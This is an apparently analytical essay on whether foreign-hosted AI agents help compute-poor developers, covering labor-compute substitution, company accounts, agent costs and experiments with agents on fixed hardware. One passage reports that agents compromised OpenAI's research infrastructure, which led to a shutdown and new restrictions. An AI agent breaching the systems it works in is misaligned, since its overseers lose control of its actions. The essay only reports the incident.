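- Manufacturing data show what happens when a factory gets more workers, not smarter or faster ones. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best.
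- A maximum speedup below 10 seems implausible to Davidson, and one below 30 somewhat implausible. A maximum of about 30 corresponds to ρ = −0.2, so Davidson concludes that ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0.
- Developers have several possible routes to better AI, and only one of them has to work. Compute is a hard limit only if it holds back every route, and Davidson expects developers to choose whichever makes the best use of abundant labor.

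Davidson derives the parameter range of −0.2 to 0 mostly from a judgment about the maximum speedup. That judgment is based on conversations with researchers and on thinking through what abundant labor could do. Davidson acknowledges that a skeptic could accept a low maximum instead.

*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* supports Davidson's side with a thought experiment about an AI company that has the same total compute as today's companies but fewer researchers and less time. If it would make much less progress, then a company with more and faster researchers than today's should make much more, because it would be a strange coincidence if the returns to extra labor stopped at today's supply. This argument is less convincing for a compute-poor recipient, which may already have more researchers per chip than the leading companies and so be closer to the point where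 extra labor stops helping.

### What the figures imply for a recipient

Recent forecasting models still rely on judgment about how well labor can replace experiments. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from the research organization METR, treats labor and compute as Cobb-Douglas, which means ρ = 0. It reports that a more complex model by the AI Futures Project has a median ρ of −0.15, with a plausible range that includes zero. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) leaves out labor and counts only experiment compute, partly to simplify the model. In October 2026, Tadepalli cited Whitfill and Wu for the possibility that experiments strongly complement labor, and left a full account of compute's roles to future research.

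The next table applies several of these elasticities to the earlier worked example. The recipient's human staff produce 1 unit of research effort on their own, and the weights on labor and compute are equal.

| Elasticity of substitution | Basis | Own agents | Hosted agents | Unlimited hosted agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Near-frontier estimate, rounded to zero | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| About 0.7 (ρ = −0.4) | US manufacturing | 1.3 | 3.2 | 5.7 |
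| 0.83 (ρ = −0.2) | Low end of the −0.2 to 0 range | 1.4 | 4.1 | 32 |
| 0.89 | Raw compute, adjusted prices | 1.4 | 4.6 | about 325 |
| 1 | Cobb-Douglas | 1.5 | 5.5 | no limit |
| 2.58 | Raw compute | 1.7 | 11.7 | no limit |

For elasticities from 0.7 to 1, hosted agents raise research effort to between 3.2 and 5.5 times what the human staff produce. The very different ceilings matter more to the dispute between Epoch AI and Davidson over an intelligence explosion, in which labor could grow by many orders of magnitude. Davidson notes that values of ρ between −0.2 and 0 give similar results until labor has grown about 100,000-fold, which is far more growth than most recipients would ever see.

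The weight on labor could matter just as much. The table uses 50%, but METR puts labor's share at 12% to 35%, based on what it calls educated guesses. With Cobb-Douglas and those shares, thirty times the labor raises research effort only 1.5 to 3.3 times. The top of that range is about what the manufacturing elasticity gives with equal weights.

At an elasticity of zero, the extra labor contributes nothing, and the recipient gains only the chips its own agents had been using. So the most important uncertainties for a recipient are whether its research needs near-frontier experiments and whether better work by the agents could reduce that need.

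### How labor could save experiment compute

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The researchers considered the same scenario as Forethought's model of a software intelligence explosion, in which fast AI copies of the staff supply 900 times as much labor. The copies ran on chips additional to the company's usual supply, so the scenario is unusually close to foreign hosting. But the company's own chip supply also kept growing at the recent rate, which might not be possible for a recipient under export controls.

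The next table gives the researchers' estimates as multiples of normal speed. The first three columns of estimates are for the experimental part of a project. The last is for AI progress as a whole and is calculated from the researchers' answers about how long several years of progress would take.

| Researcher | No bugs | Better design | Smaller tests | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 1.15 | 1.05 | 1.5–3 |
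| 2 | 1.5–2 | less than for no bugs | more than for no bugs | 3.3 |
| 3 | 2–5 | 2–4 | 10 | 20 |
| 4 | 2–5 | 2–5 | "massively" faster | 2.5–10 |
| 5 | 1.05 | 1.1–1.15 | 1.15–1.2 | 3–10 |

Forethought summarizes the overall estimates as 2 to 20. The interviews took place in March 2024, before most researchers had used a capable coding agent, and the interviewees came from the interviewers' professional networks.

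These answers don't settle the dispute about ρ, because they are consistent with nearly all the values anyone has proposed. With equal weights and no loss from parallel work, a 900-fold increase in labor gives a speedup of 2 if ρ is about −1 and 20 if ρ is about −0.07. The answers also aren't estimates of the maximum speed, since the researchers assumed a fixed amount of labor of present quality. They are more useful for judging where the savings might come from.

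**Smaller tests** have the most potential. An agent could find the smallest model on which an idea gives a reliable signal, test it there and predict the result at full size. According to the interviewees, the coding time for small experiments already costs more than the chip time, so cheap labor would allow many more of them. Davidson adds that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips. The world can therefore run far fewer near-frontier experiments than it could ten years ago, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed. This also casts some doubt on Whitfill and Wu's constant ratio.

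The main objection is that some ideas work only at scale. One interviewee gave the example of training a model on human feedback, which works for GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not improve the much smaller GPT-2. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, argues that the biggest advances worked only at scale. Josephson's team tested several methods on a small version of GPT-2 with 165 million parameters. Three methods that help at any size together gave the same benefit as using about 3.5 times as much compute. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, gives the same benefit as 10 to 50 times as much compute, but only in large models. Josephson attributes perhaps 99% of historical gains to methods that need scale.

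Nearly all of that 99% comes from very few inventions, namely the transformer and its derivatives. The team also ran its tests at only one size and relied on earlier publications for the rest. Josephson accepts that experiments on dozens or hundreds of Nvidia H100 chips are probably enough to identify promising methods of this kind. A university might not have that many, but a developer with a tenth of a leading company's compute would. The objection is therefore much stronger against tiny tests than against medium-sized ones.

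**Better design** means choosing more informative experiments and running them without mistakes. One interviewee thought that a few experiments produce most of the value, so agents with good judgment could choose more of the valuable ones. Another thought that competent researchers already choose well, and that noise in the results limits how much anyone could improve on their choices. Eliminating bugs also has a limited benefit, because teams usually find them in small runs before starting large ones, so most of the compute saved would be in the small runs.

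AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) separates coding from "research taste", which is skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments, and learning from them. In the model, further improvements in coding help less as experiment compute gets scarcer, while better taste makes each experiment more valuable. If this is right, a recipient should care more about the judgment of its hosted agents than about their number.

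**Early stopping** saves compute on experiments that are clearly failing. Agents can watch every run continuously, which would be tedious for people. If they stop half of all runs at the halfway point, they save a quarter of the compute, enough for a third more experiments. The saving can't exceed what the unsuccessful runs would have used, and a method that starts slowly but ends up performing best looks like a failure early on. Forethought lists early stopping among the possible gains, but the interviewees gave no separate estimate for it.

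**More efficient code** lets the same chips run more experiments. One interviewee thought that lower-precision arithmetic and changes to model architecture, training data and optimizers could each double the speed. Davidson expects better algorithms in general to reduce the compute that experiments need, but Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* warns that software progress elsewhere might not reduce it substantially.

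Research that needs few experiments is less limited by scarce compute. Agents could improve prompts, build better software around an existing model or produce specialized versions of it. One interviewee said that producing specialized versions is limited more by talent than by compute. The AI Futures Project expects that developers with abundant labor might shift toward research that needs few experiments, though its model leaves this out. The usual objection is that these gains are small compared with those from better large models. Josephson makes a similar point about methods that work at any scale.

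Another interviewee suggested having the AI workers produce training data, so that the next model learns from their combined work. This could help a recipient a great deal, since the provider's chips would do the compute-intensive part. But training on a hosted model's outputs is distillation, so the recipient would need the provider's permission.

Together, these mechanisms make an elasticity of zero hard to believe for AI research as a whole, but they don't show that labor can replace tests of whether a new method works in the largest models.

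### How the recipient's goal changes the answer

In the near-frontier version of the model, a recipient has a much larger shortage of experiments if it wants to match the largest models than if it wants a smaller model. The value of hosted labor therefore also depends on the recipient's goal. Whitfill and Wu don't discuss this, but their formula for E allows a rough calculation.

Suppose a leading company has 100 units of compute a year and spends 25 on experiments and 75 on training. If tests can be a thousandth of full size (x = 1,000), the company can run 333 near-frontier experiments a year. A recipient with 10 units might choose among these plans:

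| Recipient's goal | Experiment compute per year | Compute for the training run | Near-frontier experiments per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the leader's model | 2.5 | 75 | 33 |
| Train a model with a tenth of the compute | 2.5 | 7.5 | 333 |
| Train a still smaller model | 8.5 | 1.5 | about 5,700 |

Under the first plan, the recipient runs a tenth as many experiments as the leader and needs ten years to finish the training run. Under the last plan, it runs 17 times as many experiments as the leader, but all of them are tests for a much weaker model.

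This matters even if labor and experiments are perfect complements. Suppose the recipient's staff can design and analyze 200 experiments a year. If the recipient wants to match the leader, it has enough compute for only 33, so its staff have time to spare and hosted agents add nothing. If it wants a model that uses a tenth of the compute, agents could help it run 133 more experiments. If it wants a still smaller model, agents could increase the number of experiments 28-fold. Progress would increase by less, because many of the extra experiments would be less useful.

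Hosting can also increase a recipient's experiment compute by a larger percentage than the share of its chips that hosting frees. A recipient that runs its own agents on 2 of its 10 units might spend 2 more on experiments and 6 on training. If its agents are hosted abroad, it can double its experiment compute to 4 units without reducing its training compute, and run twice as many near-frontier experiments. If it uses the freed chips for a larger training run instead, it can run fewer near-frontier experiments relative to its needs.

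More efficient algorithms help most when the target capability stays fixed. A recipient that wants a model for a particular job, such as handling a national health service's paperwork, needs less compute for training and for each test as its algorithms improve. A recipient trying to keep up with the frontier uses the same improvements to make its training run effectively larger, so it can run no more near-frontier experiments than before.

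The easier goal has two drawbacks. Leading developers have probably already found many of the methods that work for smaller models, so some of the recipient's research would repeat theirs. Even if the recipient succeeded, it would still be well behind the leader, as Anthropic predicts in its argument about chips.

A recipient that insists on working at the frontier needs its agents to raise x. If they could make reliable predictions from tests a tenth as large, x would rise to 10,000 and the recipient could run 333 experiments instead of 33, as many as the leader runs today. The leader could use the same agents to go from 333 to 3,333. If Josephson is right about the history, predictions from small tests would be least reliable for the methods with the largest gains, because those methods show little or no benefit at small scale.

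## What company accounts and usage records show

The number of chips that hosting frees depends on how many the recipient would otherwise use to run agents. The worked examples assumed 20% or 30% of the recipient's compute. No compute-poor developer has published the real figure, but the accounts of two Chinese companies and OpenAI's records of its staff's usage allow a rough estimate.

### Where research compute goes

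*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an Epoch AI essay by Denain and Wu (2026), splits three companies' spending on research compute into final training runs and everything else, which covers experiments, synthetic training data and models the companies never released. Research compute here means all compute not used to serve customers.

| Company | Period | Research compute spending | Share for final runs | Other spending per dollar of final runs |
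|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $9.40 |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $3.40 |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $7.10 |

The last column follows from the shares. OpenAI's numbers come from an earlier Epoch AI estimate. MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their research compute spending when they went public in Hong Kong in January 2026, but not how much of it went to final training runs. Denain and Wu estimated that amount from the models each company released in a period one quarter later than the one the accounts cover. They estimated how many arithmetic operations each model's training took, divided by the number a chip performs in an hour, and multiplied by the chip's hourly rental price.

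The result is sensitive to the chips' speed and rental price, which outsiders can only guess. A training run of 10^24 operations on Nvidia's H800 chips costs about $2.2 million if the chips achieve 25% of their peak speed and rent for $2 an hour. Denain and Wu's main ranges are 15% to 35% for speed and $1.50 to $3 for price, and the extremes give $1.2 million and $5.6 million for the same run. They repeated the calculation 50,000 times with random draws, and each draw applies the same price and speed assumptions to all the models, so the errors don't cancel out across models.

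All three shares therefore have wide error bars, and MiniMax's is especially uncertain. Its video model Hailuo 02 accounts for about 40% of its estimated final training compute, and the 90% interval for that model runs from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2% (interval 6.4% to 23.5%). That is probably too low, since the total still includes whatever MiniMax spent on Hailuo experiments. Z.ai's total covers only fees to outside compute providers, not the hardware it owns, so its true share for final runs may be lower than 12.3%.

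Even with these errors, final runs probably took well under half of the money at all three companies. So most of the compute gap between a leading developer and a poor one is in experiments and other exploratory work. At OpenAI's ratio, a developer with a tenth of the leader's research budget could just about pay for the leader's final runs if it did nothing else, but its whole budget would fall far short of the cost of the work the leader used to decide what to train. This supports the experiment version of the argument from scarce compute, at least for a developer that has to make its own discoveries.

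The breakdown also casts doubt on the near-frontier estimate of the elasticity of substitution. Whitfill and Wu assumed that research compute is always a third of training compute, but in the breakdown the non-final part is three to nine times the final part. The two sources may separate research from training differently, because "training" in company accounts can include much more than the final runs of released models. Even so, the ratio is not constant, since it varies nearly threefold among the three companies.

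Denain and Wu measured spending rather than the number of calculations performed. Experiments usually use chips less efficiently than final runs do, because jobs fail, researchers stop to debug and hardware sits idle between tests. Agents could therefore help somewhat without any new chips. If a recipient's experiments run at 15% of peak speed and agents raise that to 20% by fixing failed jobs promptly, the same hardware does a third more work.

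### What a research team's agents cost

The breakdown has no line for running agents, and most of it predates their heavy use. *Research acceleration* (2026), published by OpenAI, reports that by mid-August 2026 the median member of OpenAI's research organization used more than $600 of inference a day through coding agents, and the member at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. At the start of the year, the median researcher had used agents only modestly. These amounts are what an outside customer would pay for the same use through OpenAI's API.

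If a laboratory had 300 researchers who each worked 250 days a year and used agents at OpenAI's median rate, its annual bill would be $45 million. At the 90th-percentile rate, the bill would be $525 million. The first amount is about a third of the $141 million that MiniMax spent on all its research compute in a year, and the second is nearly four times that spending.

The median is a poor guide to the total because a few people account for much of the use. OpenAI reports in a separate post that by June 2026 its heaviest 1% of daily users regularly generated over 60 hours of agent work a day by running agents in parallel. OpenAI doesn't publish the average, but its two figures imply at least $940 per person a day, counting the top tenth at $7,000 each, the next four-tenths at $600 and the rest at nothing. For the 300-person laboratory, that minimum comes to about $71 million a year, or half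 of MiniMax's budget.

However, API prices include a profit. Epoch AI's breakdown of several AI companies' costs cites press reports that Anthropic had a gross margin of 40% in 2025, which implies that inference cost it about 60 cents per dollar of revenue. OpenAI's margin on API sales could be quite different, but Anthropic's is a reasonable stand-in, so the next table estimates the cost of the chips as 60% of each bill.

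| Average use per researcher per day | Annual bill at API prices | Approximate chip cost | Chip cost as a share of $141 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $600 | $45 million | $27 million | 19% |
| $940 | $71 million | $42 million | 30% |
| $7,000 | $525 million | $315 million | 223% |

The comparison mixes years, because MiniMax's spending figures end in September 2025, almost a year before OpenAI's researchers reached these rates. Compute budgets have been growing quickly. Of the $216 million Z.ai spent on research compute, $183 million came in the first half of 2025, the last six months of the period, according to Epoch AI's breakdown. The same agents would therefore take a smaller share of a 2026 budget. A developer running a small open-weight model would also need fewer chips for the same number of tokens than OpenAI needs for its largest models.

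The same habits would take up a small share of a leading company's compute budget. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The illustration's $525 million is about 1% of the 2026 figure. Ten times as many researchers, at the minimum average of $940, would use about $700 million, or 1.4%.

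The amount of compute that agents use grows with the number of researchers and how intensively they use agents, but companies with similarly sized staffs can have compute budgets that differ by a factor of hundreds. A small developer that wants to work the way OpenAI does therefore has to devote a far larger fraction of its chips to agents. This is the inference version of the argument, and on these figures the handicap is real for a company of MiniMax's size.

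### How many experiments the freed chips would allow

If a developer spends a share s of its research compute on agents, having a provider host them increases its experiments by a factor of

1/(1 − s)

This assumes that it splits the freed chips between experiments and training in the same proportion as before. The next table applies the formula to several shares.

| Basis for the share | Share spent on agents | Increase in experiments |
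|---|---|---|
| The Dublin project, rough estimate | 1% | 1.01 times |
| Forum forecast | 17% | 1.2 times |
| Illustration, median use at cost | 19% | 1.24 times |
| Illustration, minimum average at cost | 30% | 1.43 times |
| Illustration, minimum average at API prices | 50% | 2 times |

The forecast in the second row comes from an informal internet forum exchange about AI companies with highly automated research. One participant expected these companies to spend at least five times as much on experiments as on running the agents. At exactly five to one, agents take a sixth of the compute, so hosting them elsewhere would allow 1.2 times as many experiments. A higher ratio would make the gain smaller. The illustration shows a somewhat larger gain for a company like MiniMax, mainly because it assumes that a company with a small budget has the same habits as a rich one.

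If final runs use 22.6% of compute, as at MiniMax, and agents use 19%, giving all the freed chips to experiments raises experiments to 1.33 times their original level rather than 1.24 times. The difference is modest because final runs use a minority of the compute.

With the equal-weight Cobb-Douglas function from the worked example, running 1.2 to 1.4 times as many experiments raises research effort by only about 10% to 20%, so the freed chips alone are unlikely to change a recipient's position much.

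The formula fails at the 90th-percentile rate, because the agents would need more than twice as many chips as the company has. No developer in that position would run them on its own chips, so hosting them abroad would not free any. It would instead give the recipient labor it could not otherwise have had. Whether the recipient benefits depends on what the extra labor can do with the same experiments.

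### When the saving is real

The calculation so far has ignored the cost of hosting. Whether hosting leaves more compute for experiments depends on whether the recipient is short of money or chips.

Suppose a developer has $141 million a year and can rent as many chips as it can pay for. It pays a provider $45 million for hosted agents, which leaves $96 million for experiments and training. If it could run equally good agents itself for $27 million, it would have $114 million left. Hosting therefore reduces its budget for experiments and training by about 16%, because the provider takes a profit.

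If an export rule or a shortage limits the developer to the same quantity of chips, which would rent for $141 million, running its own agents would leave it $114 million worth of chips for other work. Having the provider host them would leave it the full $141 million worth, or 24% more. It would still have to pay the provider $45 million, but it could not have used that money to get more chips for experiments.

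| | Own agents | Hosted agents | Change in other research compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money is the limit | $114 million | $96 million | −16% |
| Chips are the limit | $114 million | $141 million | +24% |

Many developers will be somewhere in between, able to get more chips but only at a premium, for example through intermediaries. At a 40% margin, the provider charges about 1.67 times its own chip cost. The recipient therefore gets more experiments from hosted agents than from renting chips only if additional chips of the same quality would cost it more than 1.67 times what the provider pays. The threshold would be lower if the provider had more efficient chips or made better use of its servers.

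The comparison assumes that the recipient could run the same model at home, but it usually can't, because the leading American companies sell access to their best models without releasing them. A recipient that is short of money might still choose hosted agents because they are better, but it would then be giving up experiments in exchange for the agents' labor, and it would free no compute.

Judging by their accounts, MiniMax and Z.ai look more like the first case. MiniMax gets all its research compute from cloud services, and Z.ai relies mainly on outside providers, so in that period both could, at least in principle, have run more experiments by spending more money. The accounts don't show whether either company asked for capacity and failed to get it. A country with a fixed allocation of licensed chips would be closer to the second case.

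The distinction also depends on how long the developer has to adjust. Almost every company's chip supply is fixed over a few months, because contracts and data centers take time. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that even Anthropic limited its customers' use at peak hours, and that the analyst Dylan Patel thought OpenAI's deals could push it toward lower-quality compute. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has described the opposite danger, that a company that buys too much capacity goes bankrupt if demand falls short. A recipient in a temporary shortage could use hosted agents and return to its own chips later.

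A compute shortage at the provider would limit the recipient too. Axios notes that AI companies need the same compute to serve customers and to train their next models. A provider that runs short has to choose between the recipient's agents and its own research. It could then ration the agents that the recipient bought because its own chips were scarce.

Company accounts offer one more clue about the relative value of research compute and staff. In Epoch AI's breakdown, MiniMax spent $142 million on research compute and $48 million on staff in the first three quarters of 2025. Denain and Wu give about the same sum for four quarters, so one of the figures is slightly off or the companies' categories differ. Z.ai spent $183 million on research compute and $72 million on staff in the first half of the year.

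With a Cobb-Douglas function, a developer that can buy labor and compute freely spends on each in proportion to its weight. These budgets then imply a weight of 25% to 28% for labor, within the 12% to 35% range that METR guessed. Multiplying labor by 30 would multiply research effort by about 2.4 to 2.6. The estimate is crude because it counts all staff as researchers and includes final training in compute. It also fails if chips are rationed, because a company that can't buy as much compute as it wants will spend less on it, and the calculation will overstate labor's weight.

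### Are companies rich in both inputs short of compute?

If scarce experiments cancel out the benefit of abundant labor, the effect should eventually appear even at the leading companies, where the supply of agents is growing much faster than the supply of chips. In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting eight hours of running time as a workday. Before June, agents ran for fewer total hours than people worked.

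OpenAI's agents do much of the work of preparing and monitoring experiments but far less of the work of choosing which ones to run, so an hour of an agent's time is not equivalent to an hour of a researcher's. In OpenAI's classification of agent work, the largest category in January was research and infrastructure code, and technical help and the monitoring of runs have grown notably since. High-level planning is still a tiny fraction of the agents' output. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

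The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI rose through 2026 and in August reached its highest level since tracking began in January 2025. It rose along with the use of agents, which is consistent with labor having held experiments back. But OpenAI notes that its available compute also grew significantly. Epoch AI estimates that the company's total capacity rose from the equivalent of 386,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2024 to about 1.7 million a year later. The extra experiments could be due to the agents, the chips or both. OpenAI also doesn't report how large the experiments are, and a researcher could run more of them by making each one smaller.

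OpenAI calls compute "another gating factor" that may become more important as other bottlenecks shrink. This fits the experiment version of the argument, but it is a general expectation that OpenAI does not support with measurements.

A restriction OpenAI imposed on its Astra model comes closer to a test. On August 7, the company confined Astra to more secure research environments after early evidence that the model might have critical hacking capabilities. OpenAI tracked how it allocated compute for reinforcement learning, training in which a model tries tasks and learns from a score. Over the next week, the compute allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the decline.

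Those percentages imply that Astra-class models had used about a quarter of these chips and that total use fell by only around 2%. OpenAI's researchers evidently had other work that could use the chips within days. If a recipient suddenly got back the chips its own agents had been using, it could probably find other uses for those chips too.

The value of that work is harder to judge, because the chips could be fully occupied whether or not compute had been limiting the researchers. Compute had been limiting them if they moved on to experiments nearly as good as the ones they had lost, but not if they ran marginal tests because chips were available. An experiment on a weaker model might also be a poor replacement for one on Astra, for the same reason that near-frontier experiments matter.

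On July 20, after finding that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service that ran this training, then restored it with tight restrictions. Training compute fell sharply while teams adapted, because of these security measures rather than a shortage of chips or researchers. A recipient that lets foreign agents into its cluster would need similar precautions, which could take up some of the time the agents save.

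### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the broadest outside study of a company with plenty of both inputs. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews, and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They measured progress with Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

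Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

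If AI labor really doubled the pace of progress while experiment compute stayed on its old path, the experiment version of the argument would be in trouble. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much extra labor this would take. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. The calculation has three steps:

1. Capabilities depend on training compute as well as on better algorithms. If training compute has not sped up, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra puts the factor at roughly 2 to 3.
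2. Better algorithms take both labor and experiments. In a Cobb-Douglas function with equal weights, labor has to rise by the square of the desired speedup, so by about 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so sustaining the pace takes still more labor. Cotra's guess for the present is around 10 times, close to the 12 times that Anthropic's staff report informally.

The equal weights are an assumption. With ρ = −0.4, the manufacturing value from the worked example, labor would have to rise by about 5 to 22 times in the second step. At an elasticity of zero, no amount of labor would be enough. So if Cotra's premise about experiment compute is right, Anthropic's experience is hard to reconcile with the most pessimistic estimates of how well labor can replace experiments.

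Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes that premise. When AI makes researchers more productive, each additional experiment becomes more valuable, so Anthropic would have had a strong incentive to give them more compute. METR's finding about training compute does not rule this out. Tadepalli uses a formula by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

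software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Suppose AI multiplies labor by 2.5 and Anthropic also multiplies its research compute by 2.5. Software then improves 2.5 times as fast, but labor accounts for only 55% of the acceleration, measured on a logarithmic scale. Applying that split to METR's 80% attributes 44% to AI labor and 36% to research compute.

Tadepalli has no record of how much Anthropic's research compute grew and infers the growth from the company's incentives. If Anthropic could not get enough chips, as the limits on its customers suggest, its research compute may have grown less than Tadepalli infers, and AI labor would deserve more of the credit. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduces regular figures on how the company allocates compute, which could eventually help settle the question.

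The disagreement matters a great deal for a recipient with rationed chips, which can't make the adjustment Tadepalli describes. According to Tadepalli, a developer that multiplied its labor by 2.5 and kept its experiment compute fixed would speed up its software progress only about 1.7 times. To reach 2.5 times, it would have to multiply its labor by more than 5. According to Cotra, Anthropic has already shown that labor alone can produce a speedup of this size. In both cases, the recipient would need agents as good as those Anthropic uses internally, some of which are unreleased models.

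METR also observed no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. This is weaker evidence than it sounds against the claim that scarce compute for experiments would limit progress, because a company that can keep buying compute may avoid a bottleneck that would stop one that can't. Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, along with most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check whether METR expected experiment compute to grow.

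### Why the trend in benchmarks does not settle it

If abundant AI labor speeds up research, progress on public benchmarks should be accelerating across the industry, but the evidence for that is mixed. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong signs of acceleration in three of four measures in April, but attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. That was a change in what researchers built, and it doesn't show that agents had made them faster.

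As of August 2026, Epoch AI's benchmarking showed no recent speedup, according to IFP, while Anthropic's put its Mythos models on a new, steeper trend. METR's estimate for Anthropic falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when it includes models from other developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low or that other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Unreleased models also affect the result. Mowshowitz points out that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos, with the same rate before and after it.

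Even if there were a clear acceleration, its cause would be uncertain. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* compares OpenAI's research and training compute from 2018 to 2025 with the length of tasks AI agents can complete. Both grew exponentially at nearly the same rate. Compute may drive progress, but OpenAI was also hiring throughout the period, and its researchers began using AI late in the period.

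Better records from the leading companies might not help either. Doubling both labor and experiment compute doubles research effort at any elasticity of substitution, so a company that keeps the two in proportion will make the same progress whether labor can replace experiments easily or not at all. The elasticity can be measured only when one input grows much faster than the other, which a well-run company with money to spend tries to prevent. A recipient with a fixed stock of chips and a growing supply of hosted agents would be in that position, so tests that keep the hardware fixed and change only the agents are more informative.

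## What experiments with agents on fixed hardware show

Several groups have given AI agents a research problem and a fixed number of chips, then compared the results with human work. None of these experiments involved a foreign provider, and most used a single GPU.

### Agents and experts with the same chips

*TasteVal*, published in October 2026, makes the most direct comparison. The model under test designs experiments and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent, the same in every run, writes the code. Each of the eight tasks, which include choosing training data and fine-tuning models, allows 40 hours of computing on one Nvidia H100 and 120 hours in total. The human standard for each task is the best attempt from a group of 24 experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The experts had the same coding agent and limits.

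Anthropic's Opus 5.5 achieved a compute multiplier of 2.3, so it needed less than half as much GPU time as the best expert to reach the same score. The 95% interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37. The multiplier is roughly the gain for a recipient that would otherwise rely on human researchers. On tasks like these, 10 units of compute with the agent would achieve as much as 23 with the experts, which wouldn't make up for a tenfold shortage of chips.

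The multiplier also measures time on one chip, and a recipient can't convert it directly into a number of chips. A researcher learns more from two experiments in sequence than from two at once, because the first can inform the second.

The gain over open-weight agents could be larger. The compute multiplier of the best models has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025. If open-weight models trail by eight months on this measure, as they do in general, using hosted agents would be equivalent to having about six times as much compute. The 95% interval for the doubling time is 1.7 to 5.0 months, which puts that multiple between 3 and 26. However, the quality of the models' final results has doubled only every 14.6 months, so an eight-month lead would make those results only about 1.5 times as good. The two measures probably differ because progress slows late in a run, so a slightly better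 agent can reach another agent's final score much sooner.

Experiments on post-training, which turns a raw language model into a useful assistant, suggest a smaller advantage over open-weight agents. In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave agents ten hours on one H100 to train a small model for a single benchmark. Across four models and seven benchmarks, the best agent in March averaged 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the versions released by the models' developers. Those developers had expert teams and thousands of GPU-hours, although they were trying to make general-purpose models.

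By November, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 36.2% with the same time and hardware, according to *TrainExplorer* (2026). Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 32.9%. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, from Chinese developers that usually publish their models' weights, scored 32.0% and 31.7%. A recipient would therefore have gained little on this benchmark by switching from the best Chinese models to hosted access to GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 4.8. The comparison doesn't include Opus 5.5, so it may understate the current gap.

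In the Anthropic study *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents to reduce ten kinds of misbehavior in open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The misbehaviors included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and obeying disguised harmful requests. Five agents running Opus 4.8 worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. Each method they proposed got about 30 minutes of training on one Nvidia H200, and the agents could not use a stronger model's outputs as training data. The study also had 28 human participants.

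The researchers had worked in AI safety for an average of 2.5 years, and each had up to eight hours to write a proposal. They covered seven of the ten problems. The agents found a method that beat the best human idea on each of the seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

But the researchers never saw how their ideas performed and couldn't revise them, whereas the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts, so Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct comparison. The study shows that agents can beat an expert's first guess with a search that takes little compute, which is useful to a recipient whenever each test is small. At 30 minutes each, 150 attempts take only 75 GPU-hours of training, which a university can easily supply.

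### Where the agents stall

If agents made a recipient's experiments run many times faster, its shortage of chips would matter much less. A test described in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* makes this look possible. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a set of correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3 times. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had reached about 52 times. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times.

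If a person can quadruple a program's speed in a day, the code has plenty of room for improvement. There is much less room in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard on eight H100s. Since 2024 its contributors have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under 2 minutes.

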